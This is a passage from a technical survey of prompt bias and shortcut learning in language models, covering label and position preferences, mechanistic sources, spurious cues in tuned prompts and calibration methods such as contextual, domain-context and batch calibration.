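Fei and colleagues describe a further cause, the subject matter of the task. They gave GPT-J a prompt for finding hate speech in tweets. With random English words in the slot, the model had no preference between "neutral" and "hate". With random words taken from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, though the two classes were almost equally common in the data. They measure this effect as the total variation distance between the two label distributions, about 0.45 here. On datasets where the distance was large, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing, whichever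 demonstrations it was given. Larger versions of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, did not reliably do better on such tasks. Testing the prompt with "N/A" would not reveal this bias, because "N/A" contains none of the words that cause it.

### Letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

The LLaMA-30B answers above come from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023). They also moved the correct answer to the same letter on every question of the MMLU benchmark. LLaMA-30B scored 68.2% when the answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5, the stronger model, scored 65.3% when the answer was always A, so someone who ran only that version of the test would have wrongly ranked LLaMA-30B higher.

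Moving the answer can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first option in the list, because A always labels the first option. Zheng and colleagues separated the two in one test by shuffling the letters, so that the list might start with C, and in another by removing the letters and having the model choose the text of an option. They measured the imbalance as the standard deviation, across the four letters, of the share of questions the model got right when that letter was correct. For GPT-3.5 it was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Because the imbalance barely changed when the letters were shuffled and mostly disappeared when they were removed, they concluded that the letters were the main cause. But in two sizes of Llama 2, removing the letters made the imbalance slightly worse on two of three benchmarks, which could happen if a preference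 for certain letters had been partly cancelling a preference for certain positions.

Models seem to behave differently on long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on lists of up to 160 candidates. The models mostly chose candidates near the front, even when the numbering ran backwards, so they were responding to position rather than to the numbers. A model can evidently have preferences for both positions and labels. Which one dominates may depend on the length of the list, though the two studies also used different models.

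### Model size and instruction tuning

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used two sizes each of Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each size. When the prompt included two demonstrations, every model leaned towards "No" on yes-or-no questions. Answers to four-option questions were more evenly spread. Larger models and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased than their smaller or base counterparts.

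The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a smaller distance than the base version on all ten datasets, but the improvement varied widely. On questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.036. On SNLI, where the model has to say whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 0.333 to 0.305. The base model never gave the answer "2", which stood for contradiction, and leaving out one of three equally common answers alone produces a distance of one third.

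Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included much larger models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran about 14,000 MMLU questions four times, with every correct answer at A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the others. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five demonstrations | Step-by-step answer, no demonstrations |
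|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685B) | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6T) | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces the bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but among the others, the gap in direct answers doesn't shrink steadily with size. The gap for Qwen3 235B is almost twice that for Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V4 does worse than its smaller predecessor. Telling the models to think step by step before answering helped more reliably, leaving a gap of about five points or less for every model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that the same instruction barely helped GPT-3.5. DeepSeek-V3.2's "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer, reduced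 the gap further.

The improvement was partly limited to English. When answering step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English. Li and colleagues used only 1,425 questions for each letter in Chinese, so a gap of two or three points might be chance, but not one of 20.

### Inside the network

A model's last vector, from which it computes the logits, is a running sum. Each layer adds to it in two ways. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the prompt, and each head has its own weights for how much to take from each position. The feed-forward part then adds a mix of stored vectors, with amounts that depend on what the running sum already contains. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, one can therefore take a single stored vector and compute how much it raises the logit of a label word:

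$$\text{push on label word } l = m \; (v \cdot e_l)$$

Here v is the stored vector, m is how much of it the model adds for this prompt, and e_l is the set of weights the final layer uses to compute the logit of l. The same calculation works for the output of an attention head.

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) used it to look for the sources of prompt bias in Llama-2 7B. They added up the contributions of the stored vectors that most affect the label words, without including the input. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and higher by a wider margin for "good" than for "bad", but lower for "satisfied" than for "disappointed". The model's answers on real reviews were biased in the same directions, so this looks like common token bias stored in the weights.

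For recency bias, they found an attention head in layer 16 that gave much more weight to the last demonstration, whichever label it had. Another head in the same layer gave the two demonstrations nearly equal weight on average, but tended to favour the one whose label matched the review. Choosing the label of the demonstration this head favoured would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly. In multiple-choice questions, the stored vectors favoured the letter A and a head favoured the first option. The first option is usually labelled A, so these effects add up.

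UniBias removes such components. It flags a head or stored vector if it affects the label words strongly, favours some of them over others, and does so by almost the same amount on every input. The last condition distinguishes a bias from a useful signal, since a useful component should respond differently to good and bad reviews. Using 20 labelled examples per class, UniBias chooses the thresholds that make the average logits of the label words most equal. It then masks the flagged components by setting their contribution to zero.

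With one demonstration per class, masking raised Llama-2 7B's average accuracy on 12 datasets from 67.1% to 70.5%. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 94.5%, and its standard deviation across five choices of demonstrations fell from 6.0 points to 0.6. Changing the choice, order or format of the demonstrations moved accuracy by 8 to 26 points before masking and by less than 4 afterwards. However, Llama-2 13B scored 53.5% on MMLU both with and without masking. UniBias also used labelled examples that the unmodified model did not have.

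Evidence from other models is mixed. *Anchored Answers* (Li and Gao, 2024) studied the tendency of GPT-2 models to choose A on many multiple-choice questions whatever the right answer is. In GPT-2 Large, it traced this bias to a stored vector near the end of the network that promotes words such as "A" and "An". Editing such vectors improved accuracy considerably across the GPT-2 family. However, the tests included only questions whose correct answer was not A, and concentrated on those where the model had wrongly chosen A. Making A less likely can only raise accuracy on these questions, so the result shows that the vectors promote A, but it doesn't show that the edited models are better at multiple-choice questions in general.

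*One Bias After Another* (2026) tried a similar correction on reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The correction removed the directions in the model's internal vectors that encode the letter of the chosen answer. On school mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa, an older model, but rose from 7.6 to 7.7 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

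Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, estimated what four open models would answer if they stopped at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the model first ranked the valid answers highest and chose between them only in the later layers. Its guesses favoured A in the middle layers and, on sentiment questions, "positive" until almost the last layer. Defaults that later layers must overturn could cause prompt bias, but about 80% of the early guesses from the ten most common tokens had changed by the last layer, so most of them do not bias the final answer.

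A result about social bias is a reason for caution about masking attention heads. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (2025) reported that a few late-layer heads in Qwen2.5-7B controlled much of its unfair behaviour. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the approach on the same model and on Llama 3.1 8B, but none of the sets of heads reduced unfair answers when masked. The prompt explained 64% of the variance in the score used to select the heads. In one run, masking seemed to reduce unfairness by about 13 points, but 31% of the model's output had become impossible to classify. Alam notes that UniBias deals with a different kind of bias, so these results don't refute it. But Alam also observes that this type of research has not compared the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, so it is hard to know how much the choice of heads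 matters.

### Does the prompt create the tilt or pass it on?

GPT-3's preference for "book" probably dates from pre-training, and the prompt only revealed it, although the name "prompt bias" suggests that the prompt is at fault. One can find out how much the model and the prompt each contribute by keeping the model fixed and changing the prompt, or the reverse.

Reordering demonstrations changes a model's answers even though its weights stay the same, so the prompt clearly contributes to the bias. Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the size of this contribution depends on the model. In the BERT models, the divergence, which measures the strength of the bias, varied a lot between kinds of template. In RoBERTa, a related model, it stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 for all four kinds. The bias was therefore about equally strong across them, but it may not have favoured the same answers.

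Bhatt and Ivanova tested more directly whether a model has a fixed preference. They estimated its bias under one prompt format and used the estimate to correct its answers to the same questions under another. If the preference were fixed, the correction should carry over, but it kept at least 80% of its benefit, in both evenness and accuracy, in only 65 of 624 cases. That is a demanding standard, especially where the original gain in accuracy was small. Still, borrowed corrections made the answers slightly less even on average. Corrections borrowed from another model in the same family did no better.

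Social bias, by contrast, can carry over from the unprompted model to the prompted one. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two occupations and contain "he" or "she", and asked which occupation the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often a model chose it with "he" than with "she", first from the model's plain next-token probabilities and then with a multiple-choice prompt, with and without demonstrations. In Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, the correlation between the occupations' biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94. For base models and their instruction-tuned versions it was at least 0.98. On a separate set of questions, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

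Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes, and their correlation cannot rule out an effect of the prompt. A correlation stays the same if every value rises by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor, so a prompt that pushed every occupation equally towards men would leave it at 1. The multiple-choice prompt cut the average size of the bias in Llama 3 70B from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed. Sivakumar and colleagues also put the options in random order, which averages out any preference for a particular letter. The bias they measure depends on the pronoun in the sentence, so an empty template would not expose it.

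The experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues does show that some preferences come from the model and survive many changes of prompt. With 20 to 100 demonstrations, including ones chosen to contradict the stereotypes, the correlation in Llama 3 8B remained at least 0.90. Instructions to avoid bias barely changed it. But when they began the prompt with statements such as "All flutists are men, and all drummers are women", the correlation became −0.62, so the model now tended to favour the opposite of its original stereotypes. Neutral statements such as "all people are alive" had no such effect. With the reversal, accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotypes fell from 98.4% to 80.5%. In Falcon 40B, the same treatment left the correlation at 0.87.

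## How tuned prompts and fine-tuned models pick up shortcuts

The stereotypes that Sivakumar and colleagues measured were in the models before anyone wrote a prompt. Training for a particular task can add new preferences, because the training data usually contain regularities unrelated to the task, and a tuned prompt or fine-tuned model may pick them up.

### Why training keeps a misleading cue

Tuning a prompt and fine-tuning a model both adjust numbers to lower a loss, which is high when the model gives the right answers little probability:

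$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here x_i is the i-th of n training examples, placed in its template, and y_i is its correct label word. If "not" appears only in negative reviews, a model that raises the probability of "Negative" whenever it sees "not" lowers the loss on those reviews without raising it on any others. Understanding the reviews would also lower the loss, so the two strategies can't be distinguished by the loss alone. Relying on "not" does no harm until the model is tested on a positive review that contains the word, such as "I could not stop smiling".

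Training can lower the loss even when the predictions don't depend on the review. Suppose 80% of the training reviews are positive. A prompt that gives both label words a probability of 0.5 for every review has a loss of 0.69. A prompt that always gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50, though it is no better at telling reviews apart. On a balanced test set, its loss would be 0.92, higher than the first prompt's 0.69. Training on imbalanced data can therefore produce prompt bias.

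Training stores the regularity in whatever it can change, which is the model's weights in fine-tuning and the prompt's words or vectors in prompt tuning. A prompt can also pick up a shortcut without anyone adjusting numbers, because the handwritten template that scores best on a training set may be one that happens to favour the most common answer.

A spurious cue and a genuine reason often both fit the training data. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model. One is how easily the feature can be extracted from the model's vectors after pre-training, and the other is how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it. A model can therefore rely on an easily extracted cue instead of a better one that is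 harder to extract, unless enough examples contradict the easy cue.

### Prompts tuned to recall facts

The LAMA benchmark tests how many facts a model learned in pre-training. It has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, and a handwritten template for each relation, which the model must complete, as in "Dante was born in [MASK]". The score was presented as a lower limit on what a model stores, since a better prompt might draw out more. Later methods tune the prompt on separate facts about the same relations. AutoPrompt searches for the words that work best, while OptiPrompt, introduced in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021), tunes vectors to minimise the loss above. With BERT-base, the handwritten templates scored 31.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%.

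If the training facts help predict the test facts, the gain doesn't show that BERT stores more facts. Zhong and colleagues found that they help a good deal. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and "French" to 60% of those about native languages. Always giving the most common answer in the training set for each type of question scored 17.3% on LAMA without a language model. A simple classifier that also looked at the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It could learn that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

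Tuned prompts can exploit these patterns. Zhong and colleagues replaced BERT's weights with random numbers, which removed everything the model had learned, and then tuned prompts for it. On a slightly reduced test set, OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the answers right, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT. AutoPrompt got none right with the random weights, but with the real BERT, its prompts for six relations led the model to give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. With one of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

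A readable template can do this too. Another method, LPAQA, collects paraphrases of the handwritten templates and keeps those that score best on training facts. For the positions people hold, it changed "[X] has the position of [MASK]" to "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". The added "a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, while the correct share was 27.3%.

To estimate how much of the gain came from the training facts, Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact was easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if a BERT with random weights or random word vectors could predict it after fine-tuning on the training facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

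| Prompt | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts and two on hard ones. OptiPrompt gained nearly nine points on the hard facts, so it probably does retrieve more of what BERT knows. However, the division between easy and hard facts is rough, because BERT may well know many of the easy ones, and some hard ones may follow patterns that the simple models missed. A survey of the field, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), also suggests that part of such gains may come not from shortcuts but from tuned prompts being closer to the text the model saw in pre-training.

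Xu and colleagues isolated each prompt's built-in preference by running the template empty, the same query they used to compute their divergence measure. They then gave the top answer to every question about the relation. They did this on LAMA and on WIKI-UNI, which covers the same 41 relations but balances the answers so that each appears about equally often within a relation. The table gives the resulting accuracy with BERT-base, in per cent.

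| Source of the favourite answer | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.23 | 1.05 |
| LPAQA | 6.36 | 1.70 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.52 | 1.71 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.47 | 1.72 |

This is good evidence of a shortcut because the method never uses the subject, so none of its correct answers can come from knowing the fact. A fixed answer scores exactly that answer's share of the questions, however hard they are, so the drop on WIKI-UNI can't be due to more obscure facts, although that benchmark is harder for BERT. OptiPrompt's 16.47% is close to the 17.3% that Zhong and colleagues got by always giving each relation's most common training answer, which suggests that tuning had made that answer the prompt's default for most relations. The handwritten templates' 5.23% indicates how much BERT's existing bias toward certain answers contributes.

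We can't tell from the fixed answers how many of OptiPrompt's correct answers depend on the shortcut, since BERT might have known some of them anyway. OptiPrompt's ordinary scores were 12.3 points above those of the handwritten templates on LAMA (49.4% against 37.1%), but only 3.1 points above them on WIKI-UNI (23.1% against 20.0%). Most of its advantage on LAMA seems to have depended on that dataset's uneven answers, even allowing for WIKI-UNI's harder questions.

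### Fine-tuning through a template

Prompt-based fine-tuning needs few examples, so the model might see too little data to learn a shortcut. Kavumba and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 16 examples of each. They then evaluated the model on HANS, where the second sentence always repeats words from the first. In half the items the second sentence follows from the first, as "The doctor advised the president" follows from "The president was advised by the doctor". In the other half it doesn't, as when the same second sentence is paired with "The president advised the doctor".

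After training on examples from the MNLI dataset, the model scored 98.7% where the overlap pointed to the right answer and 7.4% where it pointed to the wrong one. Training on examples from the SNLI dataset gave 91.3% and 31.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

Every HANS item contains the cue, so a model with a strong prompt bias towards "follows" would produce the same pattern without using overlap at all. The models' ordinary scores rule this out, since they got 66.7% on MNLI and 78.0% on SNLI, where a single fixed answer would be right about a third of the time. Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words of the HANS sentences into nonsense. The model trained on MNLI still answered "follows" on more than 90% of the items built on word overlap, so it was hardly using word order, which shows who advised whom.

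It is less clear where the shortcut came from. With so few training examples, the model's preference for overlapping sentences may have come from pre-training, and Kavumba and colleagues report no HANS scores from before fine-tuning. The difference between MNLI and SNLI suggests that the training examples mattered, but results after SNLI training varied widely between runs.

The results on COPA partly conflict with these findings. In COPA, a model reads a statement and picks which of two options is the more likely cause or effect. Some of the correct options contain telltale words that let a model pick them without reading the statement. With 32 training examples or fewer, the model did about equally well whether or not such words were present (77.0% and 77.4% with 16 examples). A gap appeared only with more examples and was still under five points with 100. One would expect this if the model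 learns the cue from the training data, since a few examples give little evidence of which words are telltale.

For cues that link the statement to the options, though, the gap was 27 points after only eight examples (83.0% against 55.7%). Kavumba and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but their method of finding the cues makes that doubtful. They shuffled the words within each option, trained RoBERTa to choose between the shuffled options, and labelled the questions it usually got right as containing cues. A shuffled option might still mention the flu, and connecting flu with a cancelled party is part of the common sense that COPA tests, so the questions without cues may just be harder.

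### Planting a cue on purpose

In natural datasets, it is often unclear what the cue is and whether the items without it differ in other ways. Researchers can avoid both problems by planting a cue and asking the same question with and without it. But planted cues are usually more regular than natural ones, and often stranger, so the size of their effect is weak evidence of what ordinary data would do.

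Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and they added a tag such as "WEB_INDEX_742" to every factual question. When they then put the same tag on school maths problems, where a web search is useless, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of untagged problems. After training without any tags, it searched on 1.5% of tagged problems and 0.1% of untagged ones, so the shortcut must have come from the training data. Accuracy was nearly the same with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), so a test of final answers would have missed the problem.

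Yang and colleagues also tested the mechanism directly, using a different cue, an instruction about the answer format. They varied the share of cued examples that were factual. When it was 80% or more, the cue raised searches on hard maths problems by 12 to 22 points. At 70% or less, it raised them by at most about two points. After they began reducing the reward whenever another language model judged a tool call unnecessary, the effect of every search-related cue disappeared. Both results fit the idea that a cue keeps its effect when nothing in training discourages the model from following it. However, tags linked to Python on the maths questions produced no comparable shortcut, apparently because the model hardly improved at maths during training and so had no reliable habit for the tag to trigger. Each condition was tested in a single short training run, so the threshold between 70% and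 80% is uncertain.

A cue can also appear in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trained models on worked solutions containing a planted signal, such as whether the answer fell at an even or odd position in the text. When the signal no longer matched the answer, the models' predictions often followed the signal. A design that hid the signal from the model was much more stable.

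A model can pick up a shortcut from the demonstrations in its prompt, without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, 2023) gave models prompts with four demonstrations and added a trigger to every demonstration with a chosen label. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test items with a different label, so that a model relying on it would answer wrongly. With the word as the trigger, GPT-2 Large's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

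Two controls support the explanation. Triggers in only the demonstrations or only the test items mostly changed accuracy by less than five points, so the models went wrong because the trigger appeared in both. In prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in only one was enough to cause a large drop. Less artificial cues, such as demonstrations in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible, also had an effect. But the word or sentence that Tang and colleagues added matched the chosen label in every demonstration, and four examples offer little evidence against such a rule. Demonstrations picked from real data would rarely contain such a perfect cue.

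### Whether larger models rely on cues more

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts in both classification and information extraction, but their results are more mixed. The table shows how many points of accuracy four sizes of the OPT model lost when the trigger misled them. The film and product review columns cover sentiment tasks, and the last column covers finding the director's name in a sentence.

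| Model (parameters) | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, sentence | Director's name, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (1.3 billion) | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT (13 billion) | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

The largest model lost the most on film reviews but the least on the other two tasks. The comparison between two sizes of GPT-2 is also uninformative, because the smaller model was guessing even without a trigger. It had not learned the task from the demonstrations, so it was unlikely to learn a cue from them.

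No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on current commercial models. The nearest follow-up, *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), tested newer models than Tang and colleagues had, but used cues in the test questions instead of planting them in demonstrations. On HANS items where word overlap misleads, three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat scored between 40% and 42% with no demonstrations. With three ordinary demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.3%, the 13-billion one 48.5% and the 70-billion one 3.6%. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as larger models relying more on the cue. Yet GPT-4, a much stronger model, scored 99% or more with and without demonstrations. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 3.6% to 66.2%.

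The same results show why a single HANS score can mislead. With demonstrations, ChatGLM3-6B got every item right when overlap pointed to the correct answer and every item wrong when it didn't. But it scored only 35.6% on ordinary questions with three possible answers, which is close to guessing. It was probably answering "follows" to nearly everything, which would be prompt bias rather than reliance on overlap. LLaMA2-Chat 70B scored 57.8% on the ordinary questions, so its failure on HANS looks more like a shortcut.

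Other cues did affect GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues added a true but irrelevant statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence of each pair. GPT-4's accuracy without demonstrations fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, and it answered "contradiction" more often.

Model size alone seems a poor predictor of whether a model will rely on shortcuts. A larger model may be quicker to pick up any pattern in its demonstrations, including a false one, but it has also had more pre-training, which can make it less reliant on such patterns. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa came to prefer linguistic features over superficial ones, such as the presence of a particular word, only after a large amount of pre-training data.

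### Reading a tuned prompt in words

All these tests need someone to suspect a cue before they can look for it. Reading a tuned prompt might reveal cues that nobody suspected. If it consists of vectors, one could replace each vector with the word whose vector is nearest, but earlier researchers had found that prompts that work well can turn into arbitrary or even contradictory text this way. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model put the whole prompt into words instead. Their method, InSPEcT, works as follows:

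1. Run the tuned prompt through the model and record its vectors at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that describes a few unrelated tasks, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam, and ends with a row of placeholders, one for each recorded vector.
3. Run the second prompt, but put the recorded vectors in place of the placeholders' vectors at a chosen layer.
4. Let the model continue the text. Since the prompt so far is a list of task descriptions, the continuation should describe the task of the tuned prompt.

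LLaMA2-7B-Chat described a prompt tuned on film reviews as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions were generally more accurate for prompts that did better on their task.

To look for shortcuts, Ramati and colleagues trained ten prompts on SNLI and changed the second prompt to ask which features decide each label. They counted how often the replies contained words that earlier research had found to be spuriously correlated with particular SNLI labels. These words became more frequent from early in training, while two comparison groups of words became slightly less frequent.

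They then checked whether the words matched the model's behaviour. For example, if the second sentence follows in 65% of the examples containing "outside", but the model predicts that it follows in 70% of those examples, the model's bias for that word is five percentage points. On average, the bias was positive when the suspect word appeared in the description and about zero when it did not. The difference was highly statistically significant, but many of the comparisons came from successive stages of the same ten prompts and so were not independent.

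InSPEcT can show that a tuned prompt probably carries a cue, but the evidence is correlational. The model may generate a word because of what it learned about such tasks in pre-training, although the comparison with untrained prompts makes that less likely to explain the whole increase. Ramati and colleagues suggest testing for causation by editing a description, turning it back into vectors and checking whether the model's predictions change.

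## Calibrating away a prompt's built-in preference

Zhao and colleagues compare a language model to a weighing scale that shows some weight when it is empty. Anyone who knows the false reading can subtract it from every later one. Similarly, anyone who knows how strongly a prompt favours "Positive" can remove that preference from the answer scores without changing the prompt or the model. Papers on prompting call this calibration, although elsewhere the word usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

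### The argument and its premises

Suppose that a label word's probability is the product of the evidence in the input and the preference of the prompt:

$$p(l \mid x) = \frac{e(l, x)\; b(l)}{Z(x)}$$

Here e(l, x) is the evidence for label l in input x, b(l) is the prompt's bias towards l, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A good classifier would go by e alone. The case for calibration rests on three premises:

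1. A content-free input such as "N/A" contains no evidence for any label, so the model's probabilities for it are proportional to b.
2. The bias b is the same for every input, so the value measured on "N/A" also applies to a real review.
3. The right answers are evenly spread over the labels, so the label with the most evidence is the best guess.

If all three premises hold, dividing the probabilities for a review by the probabilities for "N/A" removes b and leaves the evidence. Some methods subtract log probabilities instead, which is equivalent. The premise that the bias is constant looks doubtful, since the best template often differs between questions. But a correction can still be useful if most of the bias is constant.

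### Contextual calibration with numbers

Zhao and colleagues call their method contextual calibration. It starts from a standard way of adjusting a classifier's output, q = softmax(Wp + c), where p is the list of label-word probabilities, W is a matrix of weights and c is a list of constants. Normally one fits W and c to labelled data. Zhao and colleagues instead choose them so that a content-free input gets the same score for every label. They set c to zero and W to a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf(l), where p_cf(l) is the probability of label l for the content-free input. The softmax doesn't change which score is highest, so the answer is

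$$\hat{l} = \arg\max_l \frac{p(l \mid x)}{p_{\text{cf}}(l)}$$

In their sentiment prompt, the model gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of "Positive" and a 38.2% probability of "Negative". If the model gives a lukewarm review 60% for Positive and 40% for Negative, the uncalibrated answer is Positive. Calibration divides these by the "N/A" probabilities, giving scores of 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer becomes Negative. A review that starts at 90% Positive has scores of 1.46 and 0.26 and stays Positive.

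With two labels, calibration moves the cut-off for "Positive" from a probability of 50% to the content-free score of 61.8%. The reviews keep their order from most to least positive, so calibration can correct a misplaced cut-off but can't help a prompt that ranks reviews badly.

The gains on GPT-3 were often large. With four demonstrations, the 175-billion-parameter version's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and its standard deviation across choices of demonstrations fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On DBPedia with one demonstration, the smallest version's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 61.6%. Prompts that already worked well did not improve. The 175-billion-parameter version scored 95.6% on film reviews with eight demonstrations, and 95.3% after calibration.

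Accuracy depended on the choice of placeholder. On film reviews with one demonstration, it was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. If these inputs were all free of content, they would reveal the same bias. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, which gave an accuracy of 79.0%.

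### Replacing the placeholder

Contextual calibration for classification needs a fixed set of label words, but in many multiple-choice tests every question has its own options. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice. But a model also gives probability to answers that aren't on the list, such as "Bathtub", and this leaves less for the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath". Their remedy is to compare each option's probability with its probability after a short stub of the prompt:

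$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

If the prompt is "The bar closed because", the stub x_domain is "because". The score measures how much more likely the full prompt makes an option such as "it was 3 AM." than the stub alone does. Its logarithm is the domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. Every option gets its own baseline, so the method works even when options change from question to question or are several words long. It still assumes that the stub gives the right baseline.

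With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and no demonstrations, the score raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier ARC science questions and from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag. Averaging the log probability over the tokens of each ending worked best on HellaSwag, with 77.2% accuracy. The score was more accurate than contextual calibration on one test of whether a sentence follows from another (64.3% against 57.8%) and less accurate on film reviews (71.4% against 75.8%).

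Fei and colleagues kept the idea of a content-free input but gave it the subject matter of the task, because their hate-speech prompt favoured "hate" only when the slot held words from tweets. Their domain-context calibration builds random texts from the words of the unlabelled test inputs, each as long as an average input, and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(l) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(l \mid \text{random text}_j), \qquad \hat{l} = \arg\max_l \frac{p(l \mid x)}{\bar{p}(l)}$$

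The domain version of calibration uses 20 random texts. It requires the bias to be the same for every input within one task, not across all subjects. On three sets of tweets with eight demonstrations, GPT-J's average macro-F1 was 50.8 without calibration, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with the domain version. Macro-F1 rewards finding the members of each class without false alarms and counts all classes equally. Without demonstrations, contextual calibration cut the score from 56.0 to 30.9, while the domain version raised it to 65.9.

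Calibrating with "N/A" or random words works less well when the input has two parts. In QNLI, the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. If both are replaced with "N/A", they match exactly, and the model may take the match as a sign that the answer is yes. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found that contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI from 81.2% to 56.9%. Domain-context calibration, which uses random words, cut it to 65.6%, perhaps because the model found chance relations between those words and the demonstrations.

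### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Zhou and colleagues dropped content-free inputs altogether. Their batch calibration averages the log probability of each label over M unlabelled test inputs and subtracts the average:

$$s(l, x) = \log p(l \mid x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p(l \mid x_i)$$

The average can start from one small batch and improve as more inputs arrive. About ten inputs were enough for good results. Over 13 tasks with one demonstration per class, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4% and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.0%. On the larger PaLM 2-L, batch calibration raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1%. The two older methods also helped there, though less, and contextual calibration did better than domain-context calibration.

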